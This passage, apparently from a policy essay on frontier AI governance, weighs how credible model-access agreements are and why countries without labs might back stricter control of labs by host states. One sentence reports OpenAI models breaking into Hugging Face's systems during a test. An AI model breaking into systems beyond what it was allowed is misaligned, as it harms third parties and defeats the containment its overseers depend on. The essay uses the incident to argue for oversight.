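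Even a good agreement may not be fully credible. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. It has no equally affordable way to duplicate frontier AI, so an imperfect promise and a tested fallback are probably the best arrangement available. A poor country should put basic security before either. Woodward and Rogoyski think money spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than money spent on training a model.

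### Host states and everyone else

The debate over whether companies or states control frontier AI can seem irrelevant to a government without a lab, because it has no say in the decision, whether Anthropic or Washington makes it. On this view, the gap between states that host labs and those that don't matters more than the gap between states and companies. An agreement that gave Washington and Beijing firm control over their labs might even leave everyone else worse off, because the two governments could then withhold models more effectively.

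The best reply is that other countries also need the host states to control their labs. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, no government had ordered it, and a similar accident could harm a country that had never bought the company's products. The US government cannot promise Kenya that an American lab will contain its experiments unless it knows what the lab is doing. Open-weight releases give other countries much of the frontier capability within months, but no information about what the labs are training now.

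For access to models, the gap between states that host labs and those that don't clearly matters more, and giving host governments more power over labs could widen it. For accidents, theft and secret training runs, the gap between governments and companies matters more, and it exists in the United States as well as in Kenya. States without labs therefore have reason to support stricter control of labs if they are guaranteed access to models and some of the test results in return.
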